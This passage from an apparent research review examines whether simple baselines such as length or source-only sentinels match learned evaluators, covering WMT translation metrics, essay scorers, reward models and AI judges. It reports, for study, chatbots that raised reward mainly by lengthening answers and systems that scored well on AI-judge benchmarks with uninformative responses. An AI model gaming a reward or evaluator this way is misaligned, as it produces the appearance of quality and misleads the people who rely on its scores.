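Length might also have affected WMT's 2025 results. The passages were longer that year, and three untrained measures that use references, YiSi-1, chrF and BERTScore, took the top three ranks on single passages. Lavie and colleagues call this result surprising and say it needs more analysis. Length can explain only a limited part of the result, because the accuracy measure compared translations of the same source.

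### The sentinels after 2023

The sentinels have since become regular entries at WMT. Freitag, Mathur and colleagues (2024), in *Are LLMs Breaking MT Metrics?*, report that the 2024 competition included all three and dropped Pearson's r. They wanted to test evaluators on their main uses, ranking systems and ranking translations of the same source. The source-only and reference-only sentinels fell to the bottom of the ranking, both with an average of 0.513. In 2025, the organizers ran the candidate-only and source-only sentinels as baselines.

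The candidate-only sentinel still did well in 2024. It averaged 0.650, compared with 0.640 for CometKiwi, a trained evaluator that receives both the source and the translation. The two had the same rank, so this is closer to a tie than a win. The results for ranking systems, measured by soft pairwise accuracy, were less even:

| | Candidate-only sentinel | CometKiwi |
|---|---|---|
| English–German | 0.822 | 0.732 |
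| English–Spanish | 0.785 | 0.693 |
| Japanese–Chinese | 0.610 | 0.776 |

Every system translated the same sources, so source difficulty cannot explain the sentinel's lead on the first two. The sentinel must have used something in the translations, such as fluency.

The source-only sentinel also gives the floor of an accuracy score. It predicts a tie for every pair, so it is right only when the human raters tie. Its accuracy on single translations in 2023 was 0.231 for English–German, exactly the share of tied pairs in the human scores. In 2024, its accuracy for English–Spanish was 0.680, so about 68% of the human pairs were ties. The best evaluator reached 0.689. Almost any baseline would seem to match a trained evaluator on this dataset because so little was left to predict.

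Ties can distort the comparison in another way. Some evaluators, like COMET, almost never give two translations the same score, so WMT uses tie calibration, which treats two scores as tied if they differ by less than a threshold. The threshold is chosen for each evaluator to maximise its accuracy on the test set. Perrella and colleagues showed that this favours continuous scores over scores with only a few possible values.

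Adding a tiny amount of random noise to GEMBA-MQM's scores broke ties without reversing the order of any other pair. The noise contains no information about quality, but it significantly raised accuracy on samples with few human ties. In a sample with no human ties, the noisy version would have ranked second and the original second to last. A length or perplexity baseline could gain the same advantage over an AI judge that gives whole-number ratings. Calibrating on separate data would not fully remove this advantage, because the share of ties varies between datasets.

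*Don't Sweat the Small Stuff* proposes a different measure, pairwise difference correlation. For every pair of translations i and j of the same source, take the difference between their evaluator scores x and between their human scores y, then compute one correlation over the whole dataset:

$$\text{PDP} = \frac{\sum (x_i - x_j)(y_i - y_j)}{\sqrt{\sum (x_i - x_j)^2 \, \sum (y_i - y_j)^2}}$$

If every source has the same number of translations, this is the same as subtracting each source's average from its scores and computing an ordinary Pearson correlation. A source-only model gets zero. Large differences in quality count for more than small ones, whereas averaging a separate correlation for each source gives a source whose translations contain one trivial error as much influence as a source whose translations contain several serious ones.

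On the 2024 English–German data, the candidate-only sentinel ranked 16th of 26 by pairwise difference correlation, 6th by accuracy, 10th by Pearson's r over all translations and 11th by the average correlation within each source. To explain why the sentinel ranked higher by accuracy, the paper uses artificial evaluators that each detect one category of error perfectly. Their pairwise difference correlations tracked the severity of the errors in that category (0.74, compared with 0.30 for accuracy), while their accuracy depended more on the number of errors. A model that spots many small fluency errors can therefore do better on accuracy than on pairwise difference correlation.

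Preferring a measure because it ranks the sentinel low is somewhat circular, since the paper assumes that the sentinel belongs there. Two additional rounds of human annotation of the 2023 English–German data give more independent support for the new measure, pairwise difference correlation. It ranked them first and second, while accuracy ranked them fifth and eighth. Like any Pearson correlation, though, the new measure is sensitive to outliers.

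### Adequacy, fluency and the choice of systems

The expected performance of a candidate-only model depends on how much the systems differ in fluency. *Feeding Two Birds or Favoring One?* (Shayegh, Peter and colleagues, 2025) divided the MQM errors in five WMT datasets into adequacy and fluency errors, and scored every system on both. In 26% to 33% of system pairs, one system was better on adequacy and the other on fluency. In the rest, the same system was better on both, so a perfect judge of fluency would often pick the right system without reading the source.

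Ranking systems by fluency errors alone puts 70% to 85% of system pairs in the same order as the full human scores. The soft pairwise accuracy of this ranking was 0.81 on the 2024 English–German data, 0.77 on English–Spanish and 0.75 on Japanese–Chinese. The candidate-only sentinel scored 0.822 and 0.785 on the first two, about what a perfect measure of fluency would get. Fluency could therefore explain these scores without any spurious patterns, though the sentinel may have used some. On Japanese–Chinese, it scored 0.610, well below the 0.75 from fluency errors.

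Shayegh and colleagues also found that WMT's rankings favour evaluators that track adequacy, because the systems differ more in adequacy than in fluency. To test how much this depends on the choice of systems, they built synthetic ones. When these varied mainly in adequacy, ranking by fluency errors ordered only 53% of pairs correctly on average, close to chance. When they varied mainly in fluency, the figure was 82%. The same candidate-only baseline could therefore look trivial on one set of systems and strong on another.

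Shayegh and Kazemi (2026), in *Mind Which Bird You Favour*, criticize the synthetic systems as unrepresentative of real ones. They also argue that an imbalance is not necessarily a bias, since nobody knows the true distribution of translation systems. They treat the balance as a setting instead:

$$\beta = \frac{\sigma_a^2}{\sigma_a^2 + \sigma_f^2}$$

Here σ_a² is the variance of the systems' adequacy scores and σ_f² is the variance of their fluency scores. The systems differ only in adequacy when β is 1 and only in fluency when β is 0. The variances that Shayegh and colleagues published give β values ranging from about 0.69 for the two 2024 datasets with English sources to 0.88 for the 2023 Chinese–English data.

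To reach a chosen β, Shayegh and Kazemi give some systems more weight than others, keeping the weights as equal as possible. In their tests, this weighting controlled the balance while preserving agreement with the MQM scores better than the synthetic systems did. The available systems limit the range of β it can reach. Applying the same weights to a candidate-only sentinel and a full evaluator, at several values of β, would show whether the evaluator increasingly outperforms the sentinel as adequacy becomes more important. An evaluator that compares the translation with its source should do so.

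## Length as a baseline for essay scorers, reward models and AI judges

Length is the easiest baseline to compute, but when it performs as well as a learned evaluator, the result is harder to interpret than in the translation studies, because longer answers often contain more of what the reader wanted. If people prefer longer answers for that reason, a good evaluator's scores should correlate with length too.

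Controlling for length can make an evaluator look worse than it is, because it removes some of the content along with the padding. Controlling for perplexity can have the opposite effect. In an invented example, an answer's length is the sum of useful content and padding, which are independent and have equal variance. Human scores are content plus random error of the same variance, and the evaluator measures content with independent errors that are equally large. The evaluator then correlates at 0.50 with both the human scores and length. Controlling for length lowers its partial correlation with the human scores to 0.33, even though it gives no credit for padding.

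### Essay scorers and word counts

Automated essay scorers date back to 1966 and are among the oldest reference-free evaluators. Most learn how to combine countable features into a score by training on a few hundred human-scored essays. The Educational Testing Service (ETS), which runs the TOEFL English test, has used a scorer called e-rater since 1999.

In *Automated Essay Scoring With e-rater® V.2*, ETS researchers Attali and Burstein (2006) acknowledge that a scorer using length alone can agree with human raters almost as well as the raters agree with each other, and add, "Clearly, such a system is not valid." They conclude that agreement with human scores is not enough to validate an essay scorer.

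A better check is to measure how much of the variance in human scores the scorer explains beyond what length predicts. Chodorow and Burstein (2004), in *Beyond Essay Length*, ran this check on TOEFL essays and found that the 1999 version of e-rater explained little more than length did. The 2001 version did significantly better and depended less on length, because it relied more on topical content and varied vocabulary.

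For the next version, Attali and Burstein chose ten features and tried to make them relatively independent of length. For example, they divided the number of errors by the number of words, after adding one to every error count to make the distribution less skewed. A 100-word essay with no errors therefore has an error rate of 0.01, compared with 0.0025 for a 400-word essay with no errors, so some influence of length remains.

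Les Perelman, a writing researcher at MIT and a prominent critic of automated scoring, objects more strongly to two other features. "Organization" depends on how many expected parts the essay has, such as a thesis, main points and a conclusion, and "development" is the average length of those parts. Multiplying the number of parts by their average length gives roughly the length of the essay. Perelman's *Construct Validity, Length, Score, and Time in Holistically Graded Writing Assessments* cites a later ETS study in which researchers found that a word count could replace both features. These two features generally had the largest weights in Attali and Burstein's models, while the two that measured vocabulary specific to the essay question had 15% of the weight on average.

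Attali (2007) found in *Construct Validity of e-rater in Scoring TOEFL Essays* that weighting e-rater's features equally kept its reliability high but significantly lowered the correlation between its scores and essay length. This suggests that e-rater could score consistently while depending less on length. But consistency is weak evidence of validity here, because students who write one long essay will probably write another, so a word count would also be fairly consistent.

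The dispute became more public in 2012, when Mark Shermis and Ben Hamner reported that nine scoring engines, most of them commercial, had performed about as well as human readers on eight sets of US school essays. Perelman (2024), in *Critique of Mark D. Shermis and Ben Hamner*, points out that five of the sets consisted of single paragraphs, with average lengths of about 99 to 173 words. The Pearson correlations for the three sets of longer essays were:

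| Essay set | Two human readers | Median engine | Lexile engine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set 1 | 0.73 | 0.80 | 0.66 |
| Set 2, ideas and style | 0.80 | 0.71 | 0.62 |
| Set 2, grammar and spelling | 0.76 | 0.67 | 0.55 |
| Set 8 | 0.61 | 0.70 | 0.62 |

The first column shows how well the two readers agreed with each other. On sets 1 and 8, the engines had an advantage because they had to match a score that combined both readers' ratings, and combining ratings reduces noise. On set 2, the engines had to match a single reader's score, and the second reader matched it better than the median engine did.

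Perelman (2017) explains in *Automated Essay Scoring and NAPLAN* that the Lexile engine measures text complexity and does not train on essays about the question being scored. It was the weakest of the nine engines, but its correlations were only 0.08 to 0.14 below the median engine's, which gives a rough idea of how well a general measure can do. Lexile is not a length baseline, though, so the table cannot show whether the other engines mostly count words.

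Regressing the human scores on length and each engine's score would have been more informative. Shermis told Inside Higher Ed that most of Perelman's criticisms were wrong, but conceded that the study included no regression analysis because leaving it out was one of the vendors' conditions for taking part. The researchers later released the raw scores from seven of the nine vendors, so others can run this check.

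### Why longer essays get higher scores

Human raters also give longer essays higher scores. In *Does Quantity Equal Quality?*, Kobrin, Deng and Shaw analysed 2,820 essays from the SAT, a US college admissions test that then gave students 25 minutes to write. Word count correlated at 0.62 with the human score and explained 39% of its variance.

Perelman had told a reporter that grading SAT essays by length alone would be right over 90% of the time. Kobrin and colleagues reply that this came from a small set of essays for training raters, and that the true relationship is much weaker. If lengths and scores were normally distributed, a correlation of 0.62 would mean that the longer of two randomly chosen essays had the higher score about 71% of the time. (Perelman's figure is for the grades themselves, so it isn't directly comparable.)

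Kobrin and colleagues, who worked for the test's owner, the College Board, argue that students need a certain length to develop a point of view and that raters are right to take this into account. They also note that one 220-word essay received 11 points out of 12. Perelman responds that the strong relationship between length and score is an artefact of short tests on unfamiliar topics. In the data he collected, length explained 40% to 60% of the variance in scores on 25-minute essays, about 20% when students had an hour, and 10% or less when they had 72 hours.

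Perelman's figures show that a length baseline is specific to the task, and that a match on timed essays may not carry over to coursework. They do not show that raters of short tests are wrong to reward length. When students have more time, nearly all of them can reach the expected length, so length varies less and cannot explain as much of the variation in scores. In a 25-minute test, length may be a reasonable sign that a student writes fluently.

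Fleckenstein, Meyer and colleagues (2020), in *Is a Long Essay Always a Good Essay?*, tried to separate length from ability. They used 2,389 essays by German and Swiss secondary students, who had 30 minutes to answer a TOEFL question in English. English proficiency and background variables explained 38% of the variance in experts' scores. Adding length raised this to 62%.

Not all of the extra 24% is bias. The proficiency measure combined school grades, students' confidence in their writing, and reading and listening tests, so it left out much of what makes a good essay. Length may predict scores partly because it tracks ideas and organization that the proficiency measure didn't cover, which is the same problem as in Westfall and Yarkoni's ice cream example.

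In a second study, Fleckenstein and colleagues chose 45 essays so that short, medium and long ones had the same expert scores. Each of 84 trainee teachers then rated nine of them. The trainees' average ratings fell with length, from 3.11 for short essays to 2.78 for medium and 2.70 for long ones. The difference was largest among weak essays, with short ones averaging 2.33 and long ones 1.49.

The result has two plausible explanations. Trainees may penalize long essays, perhaps because they contain more mistakes. Or experts may overvalue length, in which case, when a long essay and a short one get the same expert score, the long one is worse in other ways and the trainees correctly noticed this. The researchers prefer the first explanation because they find it implausible that novices would be less biased than trained raters. But they also cite two studies in which length correlated slightly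 more strongly with experienced raters' scores than with novices', so the second explanation is hard to rule out.

Balanced sets like this are hard to find in ordinary data. Of the 1,308 essays available to Fleckenstein and colleagues, only 15 were long with a low score and 22 were short with a high score. A test on such data would therefore include few examples that could expose an evaluator's reliance on length.

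An evaluator can also exaggerate human raters' preference for length. Fleckenstein and colleagues cite evidence from a US national writing test that standard e-rater models gave length more weight than human raters did. This is more worrying than a correlation with length alone, because the raters had already given length whatever credit they thought it deserved.

Students can exploit such a preference if they know about it. Bejar, VanWinkle and colleagues (2013), in *Length of Textual Response as a Construct-Irrelevant Response Strategy*, studied "shell language", stock wording that makes an essay longer without adding relevant content. Perelman and three students built a program that generates nonsense essays. These essays received high scores from e-rater and another commercial engine, but they also used long, rare words, so length was not the only possible cause.

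### Length as the reward for a chatbot

Reward models learn from pairs of answers, so the equivalent baseline is to choose the longer answer in each pair. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) compared this rule with reward models on three datasets. WebGPT contains human preferences between long answers to general questions. Stack contains technical questions, with preferences inferred from upvotes. RLCD contains conversations in which a language model wrote both answers, one of them under instructions designed to make it worse.

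They also trained chatbots with reinforcement learning, using either the learned reward or length alone:

| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of choosing the longer answer | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Accuracy of the reward model | 61.5% | 70% | 80% |
| Correlation of reward with length | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Win rate after training on the learned reward | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate after training on length | 56% | 59% | 64% |

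The reward models were clearly more accurate than the length rule. With random guessing as the floor, the rule's baseline strength (Ellington and colleagues' ratio) was 0.50 on WebGPT, 0.48 on Stack and 0.44 on RLCD. Length therefore accounts for up to about half of the reward models' advantage over guessing.

The chatbots benefited much less from that extra information. Singhal and colleagues grouped answers into 20-token length bands and compared the average reward before and after training within each band. Only 2% of the reward gained on WebGPT came from better scores at the same length, compared with 27% on RLCD and 53% on Stack. The rest came from longer answers. Training with a reward model that measures more than length can therefore still mostly make a chatbot write more, if that is the easiest way to raise the score.

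For the length-only reward, Singhal and colleagues replaced the reward model with

$$R^*(y) = 1 - \left|\frac{\text{len}(y)}{L} - 1\right|$$

where L is a target length, set at 156 tokens for WebGPT, 250 for Stack and 120 for RLCD. The reward is highest at the target and falls on either side of it. As in the ordinary training, a penalty discouraged the chatbot from moving too far from its original behaviour.

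The win rates in the table are against the original chatbot, so 50% would mean no improvement. Training on length improved the chatbots about as much as training on the learned reward. With 500 test questions, each win rate has a standard error of about 2 percentage points, so the differences between the two rewards could easily be due to chance.

The judges were OpenAI models simulating human annotators, and Singhal and colleagues acknowledge that these judges may favour length. But such a preference alone does not explain the results of another of their baselines well. This baseline sampled eight answers from the original chatbot and kept the longest. On WebGPT, it won only 48% of the time with answers averaging 141 tokens, whereas the chatbot trained on length won 56% with answers averaging 118 tokens. On RLCD, the baseline won 52% with 117 tokens, and the chatbot trained on length won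 64% with 98.

Training on length must therefore have changed more than the length of the answers. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the penalty ruled out repetitive text, so the chatbot had to write more descriptive answers to reach the target. If so, training a chatbot with a reward that counts only tokens can still make it include more information. The similar win rates show that the learned reward had little practical advantage over the length reward in these experiments, but the reward models may still have measured more than length.

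The reward models' mistakes are better evidence that they relied on length. Singhal and colleagues examined the training examples on which a reward model confidently chose the wrong answer, and in the great majority it had chosen the longer one. This reliance was partly avoidable. Adding training pairs in which the worse answer came from a different question reduced the correlation with length on WebGPT from 0.72 to 0.35, and accuracy rose from 61.5% to 62.5%.

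### Reward models in 2025 and 2026

These experiments used reward models based on Llama 7B, which is small and old by current standards. Newer reward models' scores still correlate with length, although developers have tried to prevent it. *One Bias After Another* (2026) reports the Spearman correlation between reward and length on RewardBench 2, a current test set for reward models. It was 0.369 for an 8-billion-parameter model from the Allen Institute for AI and 0.267 for a Skywork model that the paper describes as trained to have no length bias.

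Those figures are lower than Singhal and colleagues' correlations of 0.55 to 0.72, but the comparison is unreliable because they used Pearson's r and correlated reward with length among one chatbot's eight answers to the same question. A correlation of 0.27 may also be harmless if the better answers in RewardBench 2 tend to be longer.

Some of the correlation with length seems legitimate. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites a 2025 study of two methods for making reward models less dependent on length. Both reduced the correlation, but they also lowered overall accuracy and more than doubled the failure rate on questions where annotators favoured the longer answer. Length-robust reward models therefore need testing both on questions where the longer answer is better and on questions where it is not.

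A preference for length can arise even without a learned reward model. *Reward Bias Substitution* also cites work on training with rubrics, which are lists of criteria that an answer should meet. In that work, criteria that required something to be present carried 90.2% of the weight. Longer answers to a question met more of these, but length did not correlate with meeting the criteria that required something to be absent. The longer answers did contain the listed items, so in that sense they earned the credit legitimately. But a rubric with so little weight on absences gives a chatbot little reason to leave out irrelevant or wrong material.

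Length is also tangled up with style. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) lists several features that reward models can favour and gives a simple count for each:

- length in characters
- line breaks, as a measure of paragraphs
- exclamation marks
- double asterisks, which mark bold text
- the share of the answer's tokens that also appear in the question

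All of these can serve as trivial baselines, but a long answer will usually have more line breaks and bold text than a short one. The scores of a reward model that favours bold text would therefore correlate with length even if length had no direct effect on them. Dividing the counts by the number of words makes the features easier to tell apart.

Length can also serve as a baseline for a method that claims to remove bias. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) tests a method that gives some training pairs more weight than others. The weights correlated at −0.228 with the difference in word count between the preferred and rejected answers, so length explained about 5% of their variance. To test whether length alone was enough to improve the reward model, the researchers retrained it with weights that depended only on length. This also raised accuracy on the hard test examples. They gave these weights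 the same spread as their own method's instead of tuning them for the best results, so a better length baseline might have raised accuracy further.

### AI judges and the longer answer

An AI judge that compares two answers should beat the rule of always choosing the longer one, not just random guessing. Human annotators chose the longer answer in 55.7% of the WebGPT pairs, so a judge that agrees with them 60% of the time is only about four points better than the rule. On a dataset where people chose the longer answer half the time, the same judge accuracy would be ten points better than the rule.

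Overall agreement can also hide where the errors are. Suppose people prefer the longer answer in 60% of pairs. A judge that agrees with them 65% of the time might be equally accurate whether they prefer the longer or the shorter answer. Or it might be right on 85% of the pairs where they prefer the longer answer and only 35% of the pairs where they prefer the shorter one, which is worse than a coin toss. Reporting agreement separately for the two groups takes no new data. The length rule, which always picks the longer answer, gets 100% on the first group and 0% on the second.

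*Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) cites earlier work showing that AI judges prefer longer answers more than people do. People's choices should already reflect any benefit they see in longer answers, but noise in those choices can produce this gap even when the judge has no bias towards length. If the better answer is the longer one in 70% of pairs and people choose the better answer 80% of the time, regardless of length, they will choose the longer answer in 62% of pairs. A perfect judge would choose it in 70%.

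Researchers can test whether a judge rewards length itself by making an answer longer without adding information. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) prompts a language model to add relevant but redundant sentences while keeping the facts and style the same. A judge that then prefers the longer version is rewarding padding. Researchers need to check the rewritten answers, though, because the model may add a useful explanation despite the instruction. A judge that prefers the original may be penalizing repetition, which makes an answer worse, rather than length.

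*MM-JudgeBias* (2026) applied a similar test to judges that process images as well as text. It compared each answer with a wordier version that had the same meaning, and found that wordiness biased the judges more than the order of the two answers did.

A test with padding alone cannot distinguish a judge that recognizes padding from one that prefers short answers. *Judging the Judges* (2026) therefore also used truncated answers, where the longer version was more complete. Most of the five judges preferred longer answers, and only Claude Sonnet 4 preferred concise ones. On the truncated pairs, all five, including Claude Sonnet 4, usually chose the complete version, with accuracies of 0.88 to 1.00.

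A rule that always chooses the longer answer would get every truncated pair right and pick the version with filler in every padded pair. High accuracy on the truncated pairs is therefore not evidence of good judgment by itself, since judges that favoured length could have passed them without detecting the missing content. Claude Sonnet 4's results are informative because a fixed preference for short answers would have made it fail on the truncated pairs.

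Another approach uses pairs that people rated as equally good. *AudioJudge* (2025) tested judges on tied pairs of spoken chatbot answers in which one transcript was at least five tokens longer. Every judge significantly preferred the longer answer. Using ties controls only roughly for the content that people value, because annotators may call a pair a tie when one answer is slightly better. If the slightly better answers are usually longer, a more sensitive judge would favor longer answers even if it ignored length.

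This preference had little effect on which systems ranked highest, and the rank correlation stayed above 0.9. Ties made up only about 20% of the data, and no system consistently benefited from the preference. It would matter more if one system regularly wrote longer answers than its competitors, which is why some benchmarks now report length-controlled win rates. Controlling for length does not remove every shortcut, since systems that give every prompt the same uninformative answer have scored well on some benchmarks that use AI judges.

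## What a matching baseline shows and does not show

Density did about as well as DAE on news summaries, and a model that never received the source tied with CometKiwi on translations. People tend to draw three conclusions from results like these:

- The test set does not require the target property. A score can reach this level of agreement with people without measuring it.
- Nobody has shown that the evaluator adds anything to the baseline.
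- The evaluator relies on the feature, so its score would change if the feature changed and the target property did not.

A match directly supports the conclusion about the test set, because the baseline got its score without measuring the target property. This applies only up to the baseline's own score. If density correlates with human scores at 0.40, an evaluator could reach 0.40 by measuring copying alone, but perhaps not 0.70. A match also supports the conclusion that nobody has shown any added value, as long as the correlation with human scores is the only evidence. (A partial correlation might still reveal some.)

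Reliance concerns how the evaluator's score would respond if the text changed, which a comparison of correlations on a fixed set of texts does not test.

In *Auditing Failure Attribution*, Xu and Gao (2026) studied AI judges that read the log of an AI agent's run and name the step where the agent went wrong. A good judge has to compare steps. In one log, for example, the agent says a book is ready to be placed, although an earlier step records that the book isn't there.

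The benchmark's developers inserted one error into each of 311 logs from an agent that plays text games. In 310 of them, the agent's written reasoning stopped at the faulty step, an accident of how the developers inserted the errors. The rule "choose the last step that contains reasoning" was therefore right 99.7% of the time, so a judge can do well on this test set without comparing steps.

To find out which judges relied on this cue, Xu and Gao added plausible reasoning to the later steps, so that the rule pointed to the end of the log instead of the error. They trained each of the two small Qwen models twice on the benchmark's own labels:

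| Judge | Accuracy on original logs | Points lost after the change |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, prompted | 58.8% | 4.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, prompted | 57.2% | 9.0 |
| Qwen3-8B, trained on the labels | 99.7–100% | 30.9 and 35.7 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, trained on the labels | 99.7–100% | 97.7 and 99.0 |

The extra text alone could explain losses of up to about 9 points, because a classifier that reads one step at a time, and so can't detect where the reasoning stops, lost 9.0. The two prompted judges therefore show no clear reliance on the cue, even though the rule beat them by about 40 points. All the trained judges matched the rule, but their original scores did not predict how differently they would perform once the cue moved. The smaller ones then almost never found the error, while the larger ones still found it in about two-thirds of the logs.

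### Models that use the context anyway

The best evidence that a strong baseline does not imply reliance on surface features comes from natural language inference, where a model decides whether a premise entails a hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. Crowd workers wrote the hypotheses in SNLI, a dataset for this task, and their writing contains patterns that give away the label. For example, "nobody" almost always signals a contradiction. Because models could do well from the hypothesis alone, researchers often dismissed the results of models trained on both the premise and the hypothesis as reliance on these patterns.

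Srikanth and Rudinger (2022) argue in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't* that this was premature. They compare the model to a person who learns a task from examples that allow cheating. The person has to cheat if the relevant context is removed, but may still learn the task properly when all of it is available.

Their first experiment compared two versions of RoBERTa, a language model similar to BERT. On SNLI, the version trained on both sentences had an accuracy of 0.91, compared with 0.70 for the version trained on the hypothesis alone. On a related task, predicting whether a new sentence makes a hypothesis more or less likely, accuracy was 0.82 with the full input and 0.65 with only the new sentence. The full-input models were also more confident in the correct labels. This higher confidence is only suggestive, because a model can be more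 confident without making more use of the context on examples the baseline already solves.

The second experiment tested those examples directly. Srikanth and Rudinger selected ones that either the partial-input model or a simple bag-of-words model had labelled correctly, and rewrote the context by hand so that the correct label changed. For example, the hypothesis "A little girl is riding her ox in a desert" contradicts a premise that puts the girl in a lush green field. They changed the premise to put her in the Sahara and kept the hypothesis the same. A model that relied on the hypothesis would repeat its old answer, which was now wrong.

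They made 600 of these examples, half for each task. On the SNLI half, the full-input model's accuracy was between 76% and 90% for five of the six possible label changes, and 42% for changes from neutral to entailment. On the other half, its accuracy was 76% and 75% for the two directions. The bag-of-words model reached only 16% and 24.3%, partly by design, since the selection favoured examples on which its original answer had been right.

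So the full-input model did use the premise on examples that a much weaker model could solve, but not always. Its average accuracy on the edited SNLI examples was 0.73, well below its usual 0.91. The edited examples may be harder, and a second person who labelled them without seeing the intended answers sometimes disagreed with those answers. Srikanth and Rudinger think that strong patterns in the hypothesis overrode the context in some cases. They call partial-input baselines "agnostic warning signs", meaning that a strong one shows that a model might be ignoring context, but not that it is.

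This evidence is not enough to conclude that text evaluators use more than surface features. The full-input models beat their baselines by 17 to 21 points, so there was already good reason to think they used the rest of the input, but DAE, a text evaluator, had no such lead over density.

### Other explanations of a match

Suppose a faithfulness evaluator and density, a measure of copying, both correlate with human scores at 0.40. If the evaluator relies on copying, its scores should fall when someone rewords the copied phrases without changing their meaning. Heavy reliance should also produce a high correlation between the evaluator and density. The match has at least four other possible explanations, and they can apply at the same time.

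An evaluator and a baseline with the same score may be using different information. Xu and Gao found this on a second benchmark, where GPT-4.1 and a classifier that reads only the words of the current step each located 82 of 163 errors, but only 36 of those errors were the same. If their successes were unrelated, the expected overlap would be about 41, so they are very unlikely to have used the same information. The classifier located more of the errors that the benchmark's developers had inserted (65.7%, against 48.1% for GPT-4.1), while GPT-4.1 located far more of the errors that agents had made themselves (54.5%, against 20.0%).

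That tie also depended on the mixture of errors, about two-thirds of which were inserted. With equal numbers of each kind, the same accuracy on each would put GPT-4.1 about eight points ahead. The simplest way to check whether an evaluator provides information that the baseline doesn't is therefore to count the cases both get right, or to correlate their scores if they are continuous, and then to compare the two within each type of output.

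A third possibility is that the feature is a legitimate part or cause of quality, as length may be in essays. Researchers can test this by changing the feature and asking careful readers to judge the target property again. If the readers agree that the quality changed, the evaluator's score should change too. If only the score changes, the feature is not a legitimate part of quality, at least for that kind of edit.

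One of the baselines in Xu and Gao's benchmark, a one-step classifier, found the faulty step in all 311 game logs. It may have picked up traces of how the developers inserted the errors, or the mistake may be so obvious in some of the faulty steps that a careful reader could spot it without the other steps. Xu and Gao's tests cannot distinguish between these possibilities.

Human raters may also use the feature themselves, in which case a baseline can match even a perfect evaluator. Suppose that raters' faithfulness scores are the sum of three independent parts with equal variance: true faithfulness, a preference for copied text and random error. An evaluator that measures true faithfulness exactly would have a correlation of 0.58 with the ratings, and so would a measure of copying such as density. The two would be uncorrelated with each other, so it would take better ratings to distinguish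 this case from one in which they carry separate information about faithfulness. If density's correlation with human scores falls when annotators check every claim against the article, the original raters probably favored copied text. If it stays the same, copied summaries probably are more faithful in that dataset.

The last explanation is that the test set varies too little, as in the English–Spanish data from WMT 2024, where most pairs of translations were tied. Or quality may vary only together with the feature, as in the invented dialogue set with only polished replies and gibberish. Researchers can test for both problems by adding outputs that differ in the target property but not in the feature. An evaluator that measures the target property should then clearly beat the baseline, but one that relies on the feature should not.

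Sometimes the outputs vary enough to distinguish an evaluator from a baseline, but the measure of agreement hides the difference. On a third benchmark, judges had to name every faulty agent in a conversation between several agents. Xu and Gao compared GPT-4.1 with the rule of blaming every agent. On micro-F1, which gives partial credit for each correct name, GPT-4.1 scored 50.0% and the rule scored 49.2%. But GPT-4.1 named exactly the right set of agents in 20.7% of conversations, compared with 1.5% for the rule. The rule nearly matched GPT-4.1 on micro-F1 because it missed few faulty agents, which made up for its false alarms.

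### Which correlations count as spurious

Calling a feature "spurious" assumes it is not a legitimate part of quality. Durmus and colleagues leave that judgment to whoever builds the test set, and researchers who study language inference and sentiment disagree about how to decide which features are legitimate.

Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, take the strictest position. They argue that in any task that requires understanding language, every correlation between a single simple feature and the label is spurious. Take the word "amazing" in a film review. It usually goes with a positive review, but it can also appear after a negation or in a sarcastic remark, and a competent reader would not decide from that word alone. They define a competency problem as one where no single feature x_i gives any information about the label y. With two labels, this means

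$$p(y \mid x_i) = 0.5$$

for every feature. To find violations, they compare the observed share p̂ of a word's n occurrences that have a given label with the expected share p₀:

$$z = \frac{\hat{p} - p_0}{\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)/n}}$$

If 52% of a word's occurrences are in positive reviews, z is 1.3 with 1,000 occurrences and 12.6 with 100,000. Large datasets therefore contain many violations, including common words that lean only slightly towards one label, such as "for" and "to" in SNLI.

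Such slight correlations do seem to affect models. Gardner and colleagues gave a model trained on SNLI one word at a time and compared the 50 words with the highest z for each label with the 50 lowest. The model gave the label a higher probability for the high-z words, by 14.7 percentage points for entailment, 7.9 for neutral and 12.5 for contradiction. On RTE, a much smaller dataset, the difference for entailment was 2.2 points. They acknowledge that one-word inputs are unnatural and that models may treat the words differently in context. Srikanth and Rudinger's results suggest that context can often override such a bias toward a label.

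By this standard, any correlation between density and human faithfulness scores is a fault in the test set. Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, thinks the standard combines two properties that should be kept separate. They are whether a feature helps to predict the label (informativeness) and whether the label would stay the same if only that feature changed (invariance).

If 80% of the sentences about pizza in a set of restaurant reviews are positive and 80% of those about sushi are negative, the food helps predict the sentiment. But changing the food doesn't change the label, since "the sushi was delicious" is as positive as "the pizza was delicious." A model that predicts sentiment from the food will fail on reviews from a city with better sushi.

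Conversely, a feature can affect the label without predicting it by itself. Suppose that "was delicious", "wasn't disappointing", "was disappointing" and "wasn't delicious" are equally common. Neither the negation nor the adjective predicts the sentiment by itself, so both pass Gardner and colleagues' test, yet removing the negation always reverses the sentiment. Eisenstein concludes that the features to worry about are those that predict the label even though changing them would not change it. No statistic computed on the dataset can identify these features, because identifying them requires knowing what would happen if the feature changed. He also points out that words are uninformative only if they are balanced very exactly, which almost never happens in real text.

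Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022) object to the strict definition for another reason in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*. In a training set where "very good" and "not bad" are positive and "very bad" and "not good" are negative, every word appears equally often with both labels. But a model could memorize the four pairs, and it would then probably get "not very good" wrong. By Gardner and colleagues' reasoning, pairs of words and longer combinations should therefore count as spurious too. But if models may not learn from any combination of words, the data has nothing left to teach them.

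They also think some of these correlations are worth keeping, because readers need a default when the text leaves something out. For instance, people are usually happy to receive a gift, even though some gifts are unwelcome. An evaluator can similarly treat a claim that a local factory employs two million people as probably unfaithful to its source, whatever the source is. But with the same default, it would be wrong about a surprising claim that the source does support.

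Part of this disagreement is about purpose. Gardner and colleagues accept that "amazing" is useful if the only goal is to classify film reviews accurately, but they object to using such a dataset as proof of understanding. The practical test for an evaluator is whether the correlation will hold on the outputs people plan to score. Relying on density is risky because developers use faithfulness evaluators to compare new systems, which may copy much less than the systems in the validation data.

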